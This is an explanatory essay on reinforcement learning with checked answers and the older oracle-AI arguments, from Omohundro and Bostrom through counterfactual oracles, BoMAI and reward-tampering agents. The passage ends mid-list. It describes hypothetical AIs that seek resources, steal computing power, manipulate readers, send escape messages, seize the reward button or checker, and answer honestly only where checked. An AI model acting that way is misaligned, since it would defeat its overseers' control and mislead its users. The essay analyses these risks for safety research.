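# Training AI on Checked Answers and the Old Warnings About Oracle AI

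## What an oracle is and what it means to reward right answers

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI built only to answer questions, with no other permitted way to act on the world. People decide what to do with its answers. The idea appealed to people who worried about very capable machines, because a system that cannot move money, order parts or write to anyone seems to have few ways of doing harm. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous.

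Between 2008 and 2014, several writers warned that an oracle rewarded for right answers would have reason to seek computing power, information and tools, or to interfere with whatever judged its answers. This argument did not seem to apply to later chat assistants, because they learned from human writing and then from human approval. Since late 2024, however, developers have trained their strongest models on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward is close to the one those writers assumed.

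### Oracles and AIs that act

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two kinds of AI that act. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes a genie as an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. An oracle asked about a new factory would return a drawing. A genie would build the factory and stop, and a sovereign would run it and perhaps decide to build another. Bostrom did not think the boundaries were firm, since each kind could more or less do the work of the others.

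A pocket calculator is an oracle by this definition, superhuman within its narrow field, but it runs the same fixed steps for every multiplication. The old warnings concern a general system that has to work out for itself how to reach an answer. Bostrom allowed that such a system could be a full rational agent that can act only by giving answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, went further in a passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes. He argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because only a tiny fraction of all possible responses are right.

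Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, because people read them and act on them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 caution that isolation guarantees little if the AI is misaligned with its users, and adds that any real AI will have bounded resources. A real oracle might therefore have a use for a bigger computer, unlike an imaginary one that already knows everything.

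### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, rewarding a machine means giving its behavior a numerical score and using that score to change the machine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the method with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and follows a rule, called its policy, to turn the heater on or off. It earns a reward of one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first the policy is more or less random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, the choices that led to points become more likely, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

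With a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that turns what it has read so far into its next output. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the question to the scored answer. In the standard arrangement that Lambert describes, the whole answer gets a single score and does not affect which question comes next, so each episode is separate from the others. In longer tasks with many exchanges, one episode can span many steps.

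Training repeats a short cycle. The model produces a batch of attempts, something scores each of them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the outputs in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The model receives nothing during this cycle. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that training is closer to breeding dogs that sit than to the usual comparison, teaching a dog to sit for a biscuit. The breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do, and ends up with dogs that sit without ever giving one a biscuit.

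### From predicting text to matching an answer

To build a language model, developers first gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust a network until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

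Much of that difference comes from tuning on examples of questions with good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score well. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way.

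Suppose a model makes two attempts at the question "What is 47 × 86?", whose only right answer is 4042. The first is friendly and sets out its working neatly, but it gives 47 × 6 as 272 instead of 282, so it ends at 4032. The second is just "4042". A person who doesn't do the sum may well prefer the first answer. If enough people prefer it, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and here the proxy (what people like on a quick reading) differs from what it stands for.

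A checker is the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward. For 47 × 86 a few lines of code will do: find the final integer, compare it with the stored 4042, return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The bare answer now earns 1 and the friendly one 0. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this reward as an indicator function,

R(y, y\*) = 1 if y matches y\*, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the model's output and y\* the reference answer. Training aims to maximise the average of R over questions and attempts. Because R can only be 1 or 0, its average on a single question is just the probability of a match. A model that ends on 4042 in 30 attempts out of 100 has an expected reward of 0.3, and the only way to raise that figure is to end on 4042 more often. In programming, a set of automatic tests can play the part of the stored number. Training of this kind goes by the name of reinforcement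 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and Lambert sums it up as "matching answers".

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) compares rewards based on human approval with rewards from a checker. Under RLHF the main problem is noise, because people disagree and make mistakes. A checker's verdicts are usually much less noisy, but on hard problems a model may hardly ever earn a point, so it has little to learn from. The verdict also captures only a narrow notion of quality. In the multiplication example, the checker gives no credit for courtesy or correct working, so a model that makes two mistakes and happens to reach 4042 scores as well as one that multiplied correctly.

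*Soft-SVeRL* also calls such rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". This seems right for the multiplication question, as long as the model can only write text for a well-made checker to read. It is much less obvious for a model that can open files and run programs on the checker's machine.

Current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For 47 × 86, it might read 47 × 80 = 3760, 47 × 6 = 282, 3760 + 282 = 4042. The simple checker tests only the last number, but training also shapes the working, because the score applies to the whole output and makes everything in a successful attempt more likely. A model that reasons at greater length also uses more computing power within the episode, whatever the cause of the extra length.

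The other feature is the tool call, a request to other software, written in an agreed format, to do something such as run a calculation, search the web or execute code. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A model that is allowed to send searches or run commands can do more than answer questions, so strictly speaking it is no longer an oracle, even if its reward depends only on the answer.

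### What the reward measures, what it favours and what the system aims at

When a model is trained on checked answers, what the reward measures, what the model has an incentive to do, and what it aims at, if anything, can all differ. Saying that the model "tries to get reward" blurs these distinctions. The checker determines what the reward measures. Incentives depend on both the checker and the situation. The system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would score better than the alternatives open to it, whether or not it has ever tried the behaviour. Any aims the trained system has depend on what training has left inside the network.

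Suppose the developers of the multiplication exercise carelessly leave the stored answers in a file that the model's tools can open. The reward still measures whether the answer matches 4042, but there is now an incentive to open the file, at least for a model that sometimes gets the product wrong. Neither the reward nor the incentive determines what the model aims at. The model may keep multiplying because it never comes across the file. Or it may open the file by chance in a few attempts and score well on them, and training will then make opening it more common.

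The standard demonstration that an agent's aims can differ from its rewards comes from Langosco and colleagues (2021). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they studied agents trained on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agents learned to get there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran capably past it to the right-hand end. The researchers call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective.

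Nothing in the training record could have distinguished the two goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this by defining a training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the trained agent always takes the best available action in the training situations. For CoinRun, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Greater skill does not solve the problem either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned idea of what is worth reaching. If that idea is biased, a better model of the world can make things worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

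*Models Don't "Get Reward"* draws the stronger conclusion that whatever goal a model learns will be something other than "get more reward", since the model never sees the reward. This goes too far, because a model could still aim at the reward, just as a student who never gets a marked paper back can still write for the examiner. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about tests and grading before reinforcement learning begins, and "write what the checker will accept" fits a record of correct multiplications just as well as "find the product". The essay grants that training could favour a model with an internal goal closely correlated with the score. Whether a model has learned such a goal is therefore an empirical question that has to be settled for each model.

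Much of the theory of oracles deliberately sets this gap aside. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the oracle as a reward-maximising agent of unlimited intelligence, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it is much weaker as a prediction about any particular trained model, because it assumes that the model tries to maximise reward, which the CoinRun results give reason to doubt.

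The old warning relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, which is something sought because it helps with another goal. Yudkowsky's example, in the passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, is a person who answers "7:30" when someone asks the time. Answering hardly feels like pursuing a goal, but it required glancing at a watch and, before that, spending money to buy the watch. Means can also take the place of ends if the reward is badly chosen. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded for hitting intermediate targets and learned to circle its goal indefinitely, collecting reward without finishing the task. The oracle argument claims that even if the reward is only for the right answer, computing power, information and access would be worth having because they help produce that answer.

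The claim doesn't apply to 47 × 86, because a competent model is already sure the answer is 4042 and a warehouse full of processors wouldn't help. But developers now train models on problems that take hours of work with tools, and a program marks the result. On those problems, extra resources might well change the score from 0 to 1. Does rewarding checked answers make the old warnings about oracles relevant again?

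## 2008 to 2014: why an oracle rewarded for right answers was expected to seek resources

The argument about oracles grew out of one about a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", including self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

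In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It has reason to rewrite its own software, because better algorithms would improve its play in every later game. It also has reason to collect space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot could use more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would both serve its goal.

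Omohundro expected this kind of calculation from any design because of a result in economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one journey after another and end up where it started. An agent that never wastes resources like this behaves as if it maximised expected utility, giving every outcome a numerical value and picking the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Omohundro thought self-improving systems would find and remove their own inconsistencies, provided that didn't take too many resources. His argument assumes that the system is already able and inclined to improve itself, which wasn't true of any chess program at the time.

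The robot acts in the world, so it is not an oracle. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the essay that contains the "7:30" example, Yudkowsky (2008) extended the reasoning to question-answering. He argued that the goal of answering questions gives an AI the subgoals of choosing efficient ways to solve problems, improving its own code and acquiring the information it needs. He doesn't list acquiring computing hardware, but the same reasoning leads to it.

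Bostrom (2005) had mentioned that danger earlier in *Re: Passive AI*, an email in a discussion of oracles. He described the risk of "turning the universe into computronium", meaning matter arranged to compute as well as possible, and considered it a rather crude failure that safe rules might prevent. The subject reached a peer-reviewed journal in 2012 with *Thinking inside the box*, which took up oracles because making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected.

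The best-known version of the argument is in *Is the Default Outcome Doom?*, a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the prime numbers that was unresolved when he wrote. The AI turns the Solar System into computing hardware to work on the problem, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The answer is harmless and is what those people asked for, but building the hardware kills them. Bostrom called this infrastructure profusion, to distinguish it from cases where an AI fulfils the wording of its goal in a way its designers never intended.

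### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the reasoning from a reward for right answers to a search for resources needs five things to be true.

1. Goal: the system chooses its outputs because it expects them to earn the reward.
2. Reach: some of the outputs open to it would bring in more computing power, information or tools.
3. Horizon: these would arrive in time to affect an answer that counts.
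4. Doubt: the system is not yet certain of the reward, and the new resources would improve its chances.
5. Price: by the system's own measure, the resources cost less than the improvement is worth.

If all five conditions hold, gathering resources first scores better on average than answering straight away, so a system that picks the best-scoring option will gather them. None of these writers listed the conditions. They argued for some and assumed others.

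Omohundro built the goal condition into his definition of an intelligent system, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, while Yudkowsky argued for the condition. Without it, a machine would not seek more computing power just because it was useful, just as a calculator never looks for a faster chip. A trained model may fall somewhere between a calculator and a system that meets the condition. If it has only learned habits that scored well in training, like the CoinRun agents that ran to the right, it will gather resources in situations where doing so raised its score and may never try to elsewhere.

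Bostrom assumed reach. The AIs in his disaster scenarios have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to get their way against all opposition. Omohundro's systems are "sufficiently powerful", and he expected them to treat any barrier as another problem to solve. *Thinking inside the box* is mostly relevant to this condition, since it examines ways to control an oracle, such as physical confinement, and how its guards might let it out. An oracle with no reach can use only the machine it is on, however useful a bigger one would be.

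Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) later argued that reach fails by definition, because an optimisation algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. More computing power lets a chess program search more chess moves, but "break into the computer next door" is not a chess move, so the program never considers it. This is a good answer to the opening of Omohundro's talk, at least for ordinary chess software. It has much less force against a system that chooses among arbitrary sentences or computer commands using a model of their effects, because that system's search space includes breaking into the computer next door.

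The time horizon gets the least attention in these texts. Omohundro's robot plays as many games as it can, so an improvement made once helps in every later game. Bostrom's Riemann AI has only one question to settle but no deadline, so it can spend centuries on construction. Bostrom's 2005 email, by contrast, had described an oracle that finds the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using specified circuits and specified sources of information. Five seconds is too short to build a data centre, but such a system could still gain from an idle processor on the same network. A short horizon therefore reduces the resources worth seeking but doesn't always eliminate them. The deadline also has to affect the reward, because a system rewarded as much for a late answer as for a punctual one has a reason to take longer.

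### Doubt and the price of computing

An oracle might keep seeking resources after it had its answer, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom made this argument about a factory AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it has no reason to make more, but it might have miscounted, so it counts them again. Some might be defective, so it inspects each one repeatedly. It might be misremembering or hallucinating, so it builds more computing hardware to think the matter through. It continues because each step makes success more probable, even if the gain is astronomically small.

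The same is true of a mathematical question. Even if a proof is valid and a mechanical procedure confirms it, the machine that ran the procedure might have a fault, or the record of the result might be wrong. Whether this particular system has the right answer is a question of fact about the world, and evidence about such facts always leaves some room for error.

Bostrom's argument also relies on a remark he made in passing about a similar factory, that there is "nothing to be lost by continuing". A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Let an oracle use c units of computing, with c at least 1, and let its probability of error be 0.1/c. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward is

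1 − 0.1/c.

One unit of computing gives 0.9, ten units give 0.99 and a thousand give 0.9999. The figure keeps rising but never reaches 1, so if computing is free, another unit is always worth having.

Now let each unit cost 0.001, in the same currency as the reward. The system maximises

1 − 0.1/c − 0.001c.

As the amount of computing, c, increases, the chance of a right answer rises at the rate 0.1/c² and the penalty for computing rises at the rate 0.001. These rates are equal when c² = 100, so the best choice is c = 10.

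| Units of computing | Chance of error | Cost of computing | Reward after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.899 |

The system stops at ten units with a 1% chance of being wrong. It could reduce that chance further but has no reason to. A hundred units would leave it in exactly the same position as one unit.

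This is the natural reply to endless rechecking. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong can gain at most a millionth of a point from any amount of further checking, and nearly any real downside to checking outweighs that. Omohundro's own "resource balance principle" holds that a rational system shifts resources between its parts until the last bit spent on each contributes equally to its goal. A system that follows this rule stops checking when the effort would do more good elsewhere. But the Riemann AI has no other use for the Solar System, so the rule never gives it a reason to stop.

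This reply holds only if the cost reduces what the system maximises. A developer may pay a large electricity bill for the oracle's reasoning, but unless the bill lowers the oracle's reward, it gives the oracle no reason to compute less. Stealing computing power would also avoid the bill, at the risk of getting caught, and Omohundro's robot gives no weight to the harm theft does to its victims.

The stopping point also depends on the price of computing and the value of a right answer. If the price per unit falls by a factor of a hundred, or a right answer becomes worth 100 instead of 1, the best amount of computing rises tenfold, to 100 units. So the more a developer rewards correctness relative to effort, the further the system goes before it stops. The curve 0.1/c is made up, however. On some real problems, the first few units may not help at all and the thousandth may solve the problem,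 so a large purchase can be worthwhile even when a small one isn't.

The risk of being shut down also counts against seizing resources. At ten units, all the computing in the universe could add only 0.01 to the oracle's chance of being right. If trying to seize more hardware carried a 2% risk that someone would shut the oracle down before it answered, the attempt would lower its overall chance of answering correctly. Bostrom proposed an incentive scheme along these lines. An AI would value secret numerical keys that its operators hand out at a steady rate, and it would get 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get from the first key, 99% of the remainder from the second, and so on. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next key and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI always does better to cooperate. He was not confident in the scheme. The AI might reasonably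 worry that its operators would change their minds or fall ill, and if it thought that likely enough, taking the keys by force could be safer.

Bostrom also considered letting the AI stop at the first plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. In the example above, two units of computing are enough for that. But a plan that uses a billion units also qualifies, and the rule doesn't rank it any lower. He pointed out that the first plan to occur to a superintelligence might well be the most extreme one. Unlike the threshold, a penalty for using resources makes the modest plan score better than the extravagant one.

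### Manipulating readers and seizing the judge

The oracle in these examples earns its reward by being right. Two further warnings concern an oracle that earns it by changing the questions it is asked or what counts as right. Both depend on a sixth condition, influence, which means that the system's outputs can affect the questions, the outcome or the verdict.

Bostrom noticed that an oracle with the goal of being accurate across all the questions it will ever receive has an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones. His remedy was to load a single question before the program starts and have the oracle shut down after answering. To ask a second question, the operators would reset the machine and run the same program again. Yudkowsky's essay mentions the extreme case, a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get quick answers.

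Limiting the oracle to one question doesn't stop it from influencing the outcome it is asked about. In 2012 Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle reports that no cure exists and that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost, and the forecast proves accurate. The oracle needs only a good model of how the patient will react, not extra hardware. Later designs, such as counterfactual oracles, tried to remove this incentive by scoring only answers that nobody had read.

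The other way is to take over whatever gives the reward. Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of its wins in its memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Writers on AI call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever and ignored food. Omohundro thought that a robot with the goal of actually winning games would have no reason to do this. It would have reason to protect the count from corruption, because a false count would mislead it about how it was doing.

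An oracle that aims for a high score may gain a great deal by taking control of its checker, which would not help an oracle that aims for the true answer. This difference hardly matters for gathering resources, since a bigger computer helps with both aims.

Bostrom added that an AI which had captured its reward might still seek resources to protect it, since another backup system, or more hardware to search for threats it had missed, could always help. This argument applies only to a system that values future rewards, because an oracle that aims for a single score has nothing left to protect once it receives that score.

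Sealing the checker and fixing the answer in advance would therefore address the last two warnings but not the first. The Riemann AI tries to get a bigger computer, and it never tampers with anything that judges its work.

### The case for building oracles

Several people who took these dangers seriously still thought oracles were worth building. In his 2005 email, Bostrom argued that it seems easier to specify the goal of answering questions within simple limits than the goal of remaking the world as humanity wishes. People could ask the oracle for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build a more ambitious AI safely, before committing to anything irreversible. He accepted that whoever controlled the questions would have great power, but saw this as a problem with every kind of advanced AI.

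By 2014 Bostrom had a fuller list of precautions. Confinement suits an oracle better than an AI that has to act, because the oracle only needs a way to deliver text. Its designers could tell it to work from a stored copy of the internet and to use no more than a fixed number of computing steps. If the limit on steps holds, it resolves the Riemann case, since the oracle would gain nothing by turning more matter into computers. Bostrom worried that a system that came to understand physics differently from its designers might also interpret the rule differently. The designers would have defined "designated resources" in terms of objects they recognise, such as computers, and a superintelligence might conclude that the world is not made up of such objects.

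Yudkowsky had raised a similar difficulty in *Dreams of Friendliness* with a cruder rule, an infinite penalty for any effect on the world other than through answers. Even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it, so every option open to the machine carries the infinite penalty and the rule can't favour one over another. He thought confining a system's aims to answering questions was a hard technical problem, and that the word "just" in "just answer questions" tended to hide this, but he said explicitly that he was not calling oracles impossible.

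Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most direct attack on the goal condition in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It works out a route and displays it, and the user decides. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between such a tool and an agent.

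Yudkowsky answered that a tool able to outdo humanity on hard problems would have to be very different inside. It took about thirty years of research, and specially written programs on a cluster of computers, to show how to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position in at most 20 moves. An oracle that improved on such results would have to invent and write its own programs. He also argued that "show the user a plan" still has to be specified mathematically, and the result may be an instruction to choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality. The oracle would then be choosing outputs for their effect on a person.

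Both men had a point. A program can search enormous numbers of routes or proofs without considering how to get a faster processor, so great skill at a task does not by itself show that a system meets the goal condition in the form the argument depends on. But a system that writes its own programs and predicts how its readers will respond can choose from many more kinds of action, so Google Maps is a poor guide to what it would choose.

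Bostrom's strongest case for oracles was that people could check some of their answers without trusting them. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, because a simple mechanical procedure can test every step. Where checking takes a lot of work, people could verify a random sample and have some confidence in the rest, although a deceptive oracle might answer correctly only where it expected someone could check. Easy checking also lets a developer reward right answers automatically. Checking protects people from a false proof, but it would not have protected them from the Riemann AI, whose proof could be flawless, because a proof contains no information about where the computing power came from.

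## 2017 to 2022: question-answering designs meant to remove the incentive

In 2017, researchers began to express the warnings about oracles in small mathematical models. They could then trace what an answer can change in the world and whether that change would bring the oracle any reward. Most of the resulting designs remove either the influence condition or the horizon condition.

### An answer that nobody reads

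Armstrong and O'Rorke consider the worst case, in which at least one message the oracle could write would persuade its readers to let it out, and escaping earns the highest possible reward. An oracle of unlimited intelligence would find and send that message. If the operators always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would have no incentive to send the message, but also none to write anything useful.

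Their counterfactual oracle gets round this by hiding a few answers at random. Suppose the question is what a company's shares will cost in three months. The oracle writes down a number, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only afterwards read the number. Once in a while, perhaps one round in a hundred, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the number, waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The reward is

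R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the eventual price, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². On average this rule gives its best score when o is the expected price. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is the expected price in a world where nobody has read the forecast.

In this design, the oracle gains nothing by writing an escape message, because it can earn a reward only when nobody will read its answer. Its reward is already set to zero before anyone reads one.

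Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it, and its error on those rounds fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because they predicted profits as if nobody would read them. For example, a company that would have made 6 gets a forecast of 6, but makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once investors have read it. The design removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

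This removes the influence condition where readers are concerned, provided the operators take some precautions. The scoring system has to be safe from the oracle. It also has to be able to settle the question, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure. And the operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what people will do after reading the second one's answer.

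The design does not remove an oracle's incentive to seek resources. Multiplying every score by a one-in-a-hundred chance doesn't change which answer scores best, so an oracle that could take over an idle processor without penalty while it worked would still have a reason to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that their oracle can affect the world only through its answer.

Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to pick its answer from a list that the operators believe to be safe. People always read the answer. In the extreme case the list is just "yes" and "no". If the question is which share will do best next week, the list would be companies, and the reward would fall in equal steps from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. This limits the oracle's influence, because no entry on the list is an escape message. The oracle can still have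 some influence, since naming a company may lead people to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

A safe list protects the operators from individual answers, but not from answers that are dangerous in combination. For example, operators who trust any message of up to five bits might need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. This is safe if they can check the first half before they ask for the second. If they can only check the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the escape that followed. A single oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could do the same, so the design must also limit the oracle to a short reward horizon.

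### Incentive and ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a way to identify an agent's incentives from a diagram in which shapes stand for variables and arrows for causal effects. The diagram for an oracle needs four shapes: question, answer, world state and reward. Arrows run from the question to the answer and also to the reward, because what counts as right depends on what the user asked. Arrows run from the answer to the reward and also to the world state, because people read the answer and act on it. The last arrow runs from the world state to the reward, because the outcome determines whether the answer was right.

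Roughly speaking, a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward, and it can influence the thing only if a path leads there from its own decision. With an ordinary oracle, the world state meets both conditions. The counterfactual oracle breaks the path in one of two places, depending on the draw. When people read the answer, the oracle can influence the world but gains nothing by it, because the reward is always zero and no arrow leads to the reward. When the answer counts toward the reward, no arrow leads from the answer to the world state, so the oracle can't influence the world even though it would gain from doing so.

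Everitt and colleagues also have a rule for what a system would benefit from knowing, and the counterfactual oracle does less well by it. A system has an incentive to observe something if knowing it before the decision would raise the expected reward. One of their examples is a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. Under this rule, the oracle in the share-price question has an incentive to see the company's unpublished accounts, and this incentive is fully present in the rounds that count toward its reward. The oracle can act on it only if it has a way to get at the accounts.

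The method assumes a perfectly rational system and a correct diagram, and a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on which arrows the modeller leaves out. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with independently produced answers, without any arrow from the system's answer to the world state. It puts automatically checked proofs in the same group. This is reasonable, since announcing a theorem can't make it true. But the diagram also assumes that the system can't tamper with the checking program, and whether that is true depends on how well people have built the program.

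Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that the counterfactual oracle is a form of online supervised learning, in which an erasure is an episode that the operators have picked for training. The oracle can't predict which episodes they will pick, so good behavior in training should carry over to the answers people read. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made much the same argument earlier, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

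Dai at first thought this arrangement ruled out reward hacking, because a simple program compares a hidden answer with a label the oracle had no part in producing. Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that the comparison happens on a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with. Dai later accepted a version of this objection. One system might minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, while another minimises the number the grading machine outputs. Training can't select one over the other, because they behave identically until the second gets a chance to tamper. Even the first could reduce the distance by changing the label. Christiano replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't optimise for tampering. If he is right, the danger comes from the aims a network happens to acquire in training, as with the CoinRun agents.

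### Ending the episode before the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, targeted the horizon condition instead. Their agent, BoMAI, chooses its outputs only to maximize reward in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1, though a program could give the rewards for simple tasks. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero.

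BoMAI can't gain power outside its room until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received every reward it is designed to maximize. It would therefore have no use for a plan to take over the world, even if it knew exactly how to do it. This is stronger protection than a secure room alone, because it doesn't depend on the agent failing to find a way out through the operator. It still depends on the room, though, because an agent with an internet connection can reach the outside world while its episode is still running.

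The influence condition still holds inside the room. BoMAI earns reward by convincing the operator that its solution is right, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. BoMAI could also try blackmail, by threatening damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this very dangerous, because BoMAI could carry out a threat only through the operator, who can choose not to act after leaving.

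A harder problem is that the reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with that memory cell, BoMAI's past episodes fit two beliefs equally well, that its reward is what the operator gives and that its reward is what the cell contains. Under the second belief, BoMAI might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting something that alters the cell after the door has opened.

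Cohen and colleagues respond by biasing the agent against models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β below 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The agent should eventually discard a model that tracks events outside the room during the episode, because it should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI ends up planning only with harmless models approaches 1.

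The proof assumes that the harmful models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues support this with a survey of game-playing programs, in which the better performers used more memory in larger environments. The result also holds only in the long run, and only for an agent whose hypotheses include a perfect model of the entire world. They call their algorithm "wildly intractable".

BoMAI seeks reward only within one episode because its designers define it that way, whereas a trained network may or may not have the same limit. In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter, Ofer, imagined a training method that scrambles the whole network after every failed episode and leaves it unchanged after every success. Although this method uses the result of only one episode at a time, the network that survives will be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps because it uses each episode to prepare for the next.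 Christiano answered that most commonly used methods do optimise reward within the episode. Evan Hubinger thought a network might still develop aims that extend to later episodes, if such aims are simpler to learn.

### Agents that work out where reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed the memory-cell problem into a general argument about agents that plan over the long term in a world they have to learn about. Cohen and Hutter concluded in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

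Suppose an agent receives its reward when someone in an office presses a button. Its experience suggests either that doing the job well brings reward or that the button does. The agent can find out by getting someone to press the button when it hasn't done the job. If the reward arrives, the agent has a reason to take control of the button, and then to gather enough power that nobody can take it back. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through the six assumptions behind this:

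1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the physical signal is what matters.
4. It can run an experiment to separate the two explanations, and the experiment is cheap.
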